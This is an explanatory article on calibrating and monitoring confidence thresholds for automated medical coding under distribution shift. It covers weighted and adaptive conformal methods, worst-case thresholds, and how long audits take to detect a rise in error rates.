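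Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a penalty that grows with the remaining difference between the old and new scores. The operator can't measure this penalty without labels from the new cases. A penalty of 0.4 percentage points is tolerable if α is 10%, but if α is 0.1%, the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 0.5%, five times the target.

Unequal weights also increase the number of labels needed. The method reserves a weight for the new case, equal to the largest weight in the calibration set, and gives it the infinite score described earlier. In the hospital's example, with 1,000 labelled notes, the reserved share is 6 / 1,006, or 0.6%. Because this is more than 0.1%, every prediction set would have to contain every code. The hospital would need about 6,000 labelled notes to avoid this, compared with 999 if the mixture had not changed.

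Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address cases from known groups in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new case belongs to each group, then weight the groups' calibration scores by those probabilities. In tests on photographs from 26 groups, with 100 simulated mixtures and a target of 95%, the weighted threshold met the target in every mixture, while the ordinary one fell short in some. The simplest version of the guarantee requires the classifier to be right on average about each group's share of the new mixture, even if it misclassifies some cases.

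One version needs no group labels and instead weights calibration cases by their similarity to the new case. It met the target in most of the mixtures. The researchers also used it to flag wrong answers from Llama-3-8B as the mix of trivia and arithmetic questions changed. The share of wrong answers it flagged stayed closer to the target than with an ordinary threshold. These tests only changed the proportions of groups already in the calibration set, so they don't show how well the method works on a new group.

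Another approach is to improve the score itself by training it on more than one domain. For question answering, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a separate model to predict the main model's errors, using questions from the main model's own domain and one other, and tested it on questions that included a third. Signs of unfamiliarity learned from one new domain may carry over to the next. This can improve how the score ranks answers, but it gives no guarantee for a domain with no labelled examples.

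### Worst-case thresholds

An operator who doesn't know which mixture or settings to expect can prepare for the worst case. For prediction sets, this means finding a threshold for each group or setting and using the one that gives the largest sets. Enlarging a set never removes the right answer, so coverage holds for every group and therefore for every mixture of them.

Using the worst-case threshold makes the sets larger. In the photograph tests, it met the target in all 100 mixtures but covered far more than the required 95%. Doula and Mühlhäuser's version restored coverage for nearly all combinations of model and test, but it also produced larger sets. It protects only against the settings the operator has calibrated.

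For single answers, a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted answers, so the strictest of the groups' thresholds isn't necessarily safe for all of them. The operator has to either check one shared threshold on every group or keep a separate threshold for each. If the error rate among accepted answers is below 0.1% in every group, it is also below 0.1% in any mixture of the groups, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates.

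In the hospital's example, the hard notes have an error rate of 1%. If no confidence threshold brings that rate below 0.1%, the hospital can have people review all of the hard notes, provided it can identify them, for instance by department. That adds 4,000 reviews a month, which cost $20,000, and leaves an error rate of 0.05% among the remaining notes. If hard notes later rise to 30%, the hospital would have to review 24,000 of them a month at a cost of $120,000, but the error rate among the remaining notes would stay at 0.05%.

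### Thresholds that adapt

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for cases that arrive one after another. In the form that Kotte applies to accepting single answers, the system adjusts its threshold after every case:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (error − α).

Here "error" is 1 if the system accepted the last answer and it was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The step size is γ. An error makes the system stricter, and every other outcome makes it slightly more lenient. The formula printed in Kotte's paper has the opposite sign, which would make the system accept more after each error. If the program used that sign too, we can learn little about the method from its results.

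The rule suits loose targets better than strict ones. With α at 0.1% and γ at 0.01, Kotte's main setting, one error raises the threshold by about 0.01, and the threshold takes 999 error-free cases to come back down. For a model whose scores cluster near the top, a step of 0.01 could exclude most notes at once.

Over T cases, the average of "error" can differ from the target α by at most 1 / (γT), as long as the threshold stays between 0 and 1. After 100,000 notes, the average could be as high as 0.2%, twice the target. Declined notes count as successes in this average, so the error rate among accepted notes could be higher still.

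Kotte compared this adaptive rule with a fixed threshold under several kinds of shift. When the test cases came later in the original order of the data, the fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive rule in 1 of 25. When Kotte made difficult cases up to three times as common, the fixed threshold's failures rose from 8% to 56% of configurations, while the adaptive rule's stayed below 12%. The study's original run, which produced these figures, may have used the flawed program mentioned earlier, so they may overstate how often the fixed threshold fails.

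The adaptive rule did not help when the data changed completely. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, such as from names in news stories to names in informal online text. The fixed threshold missed the 10% target on 14 of 16 such transfers, and the adaptive rule also missed it on 14 at each of seven step sizes. The runs that met the target declined almost everything.

The base error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%. Even with a perfect ranking, a system would have had to decline at least a third of the cases at a 40% error rate and at least 82% at an 84% error rate. Most of these systems would have been hard to certify even without any shift, so we can't use the 14 failures to estimate how often a system that starts with a 5% error rate would fail.

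### Why the hospital needs outcomes from accepted notes

Kotte also tested a monitor that stops using a threshold when there is too little evidence to support it. It works like the betting test described earlier, with a separate imaginary gambler for each threshold. Before each new case, the monitor checks which gamblers have won enough, and it accepts the case only at a threshold that passes. It did not miss the target on any of the 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it still accepted 65% to 97% of cases.

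This monitor received the correct answer for every case, including those it declined. Kotte proves that a system that receives outcomes only for the cases it accepts cannot guarantee its error rate under every possible shift, unless it never accepts anything. Once such a system stops accepting cases, it receives no more outcomes, so it has no evidence of when it would be safe to start again.

The hospital has the opposite problem. It gets labels without extra work for the notes that the system declines, but it has to audit accepted notes to get labels for them. If two hospitals had identical notes, scores and results on declined notes, an adaptive threshold updated using only the declined notes would be the same at both, even if the error rate among accepted notes were 0.1% at one and 0.5% at the other.

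An operator can't detect the difference by any analysis of the scores alone, either. Jiang and colleagues construct two populations in which a system produces the same scores and is right half the time. Suppose the operator accepts only the half of cases with the largest gap between the two highest-scoring options. All the accepted answers are right in one population, but only half of them are right in the other.

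Unlabelled data can still give an early warning of some shifts. If the hospital can identify hard notes, a rise in their share from 5% to 30% would be obvious in a sample of 100. A sudden change in the acceptance rate or the average note length is also a reason to investigate. But these signals would not reveal a change in the coding rules, which can make a previously correct answer wrong without changing the note or the score.

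### How quickly an audit detects a change

Suppose the error rate among accepted notes rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The hospital audits a random 1% of the 80,000 notes it accepts each month and raises an alarm if a batch of audited notes contains too many errors. With small batches, the hospital gets results sooner but often misses the increase.

| Notes in the batch | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 0.5% | Time to audit the batch | Wrong codes accepted meanwhile |
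|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 2 | 5% | 52% | 2 weeks | 175 |
| 1,100 | 4 | 3% | 80% | 6 weeks | 550 |
| 1,830 | 5 | 4% | 95% | 10 weeks | 915 |

These times assume that the change happens just as a batch begins. If it happens halfway through, the error-free notes from before the change make an alarm less likely in that batch. Each batch also has its own chance of a false alarm, so false alarms add up over the years.

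The hospital can instead update a running score after every audited note. The score starts at 1, is multiplied by 5 after each error and by about 0.996 after each correct note, and triggers an alarm when it reaches 20. If the true error rate is 0.1% or less, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If the rate is 0.5% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 900 audited notes on average, or about five weeks. A long run of correct notes lowers the score, which delays the alarm if the error rate later rises. The hospital would therefore have to reset the score to 1 from time to time, which would lead to more false alarms.

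Small changes are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, the hospital would have to audit nearly 30,000 notes, which would take about three years at 800 a month. Such a rise would add 40 wrong codes every month.

Auditing new sources more heavily can shorten the delay. A rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% means about 320 extra errors a month. If they all come from one new clinic with 4,000 accepted notes, about 8% of that clinic's accepted codes are wrong, and an audit of 50 of its notes has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. When the hospital knows about a change in advance, such as a new clinic, a new model version or revised coding rules, it can avoid most of the damage by returning to shadow mode until it has a new certificate.

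An alarm protects patients only if people can take over the system's work. Without automatic acceptance, the hospital's coders would have to review 100,000 notes a month instead of 20,000. If the hospital has kept only enough staff to review 20,000, it will have to either let a long backlog build up or keep using a system it no longer has reason to trust.
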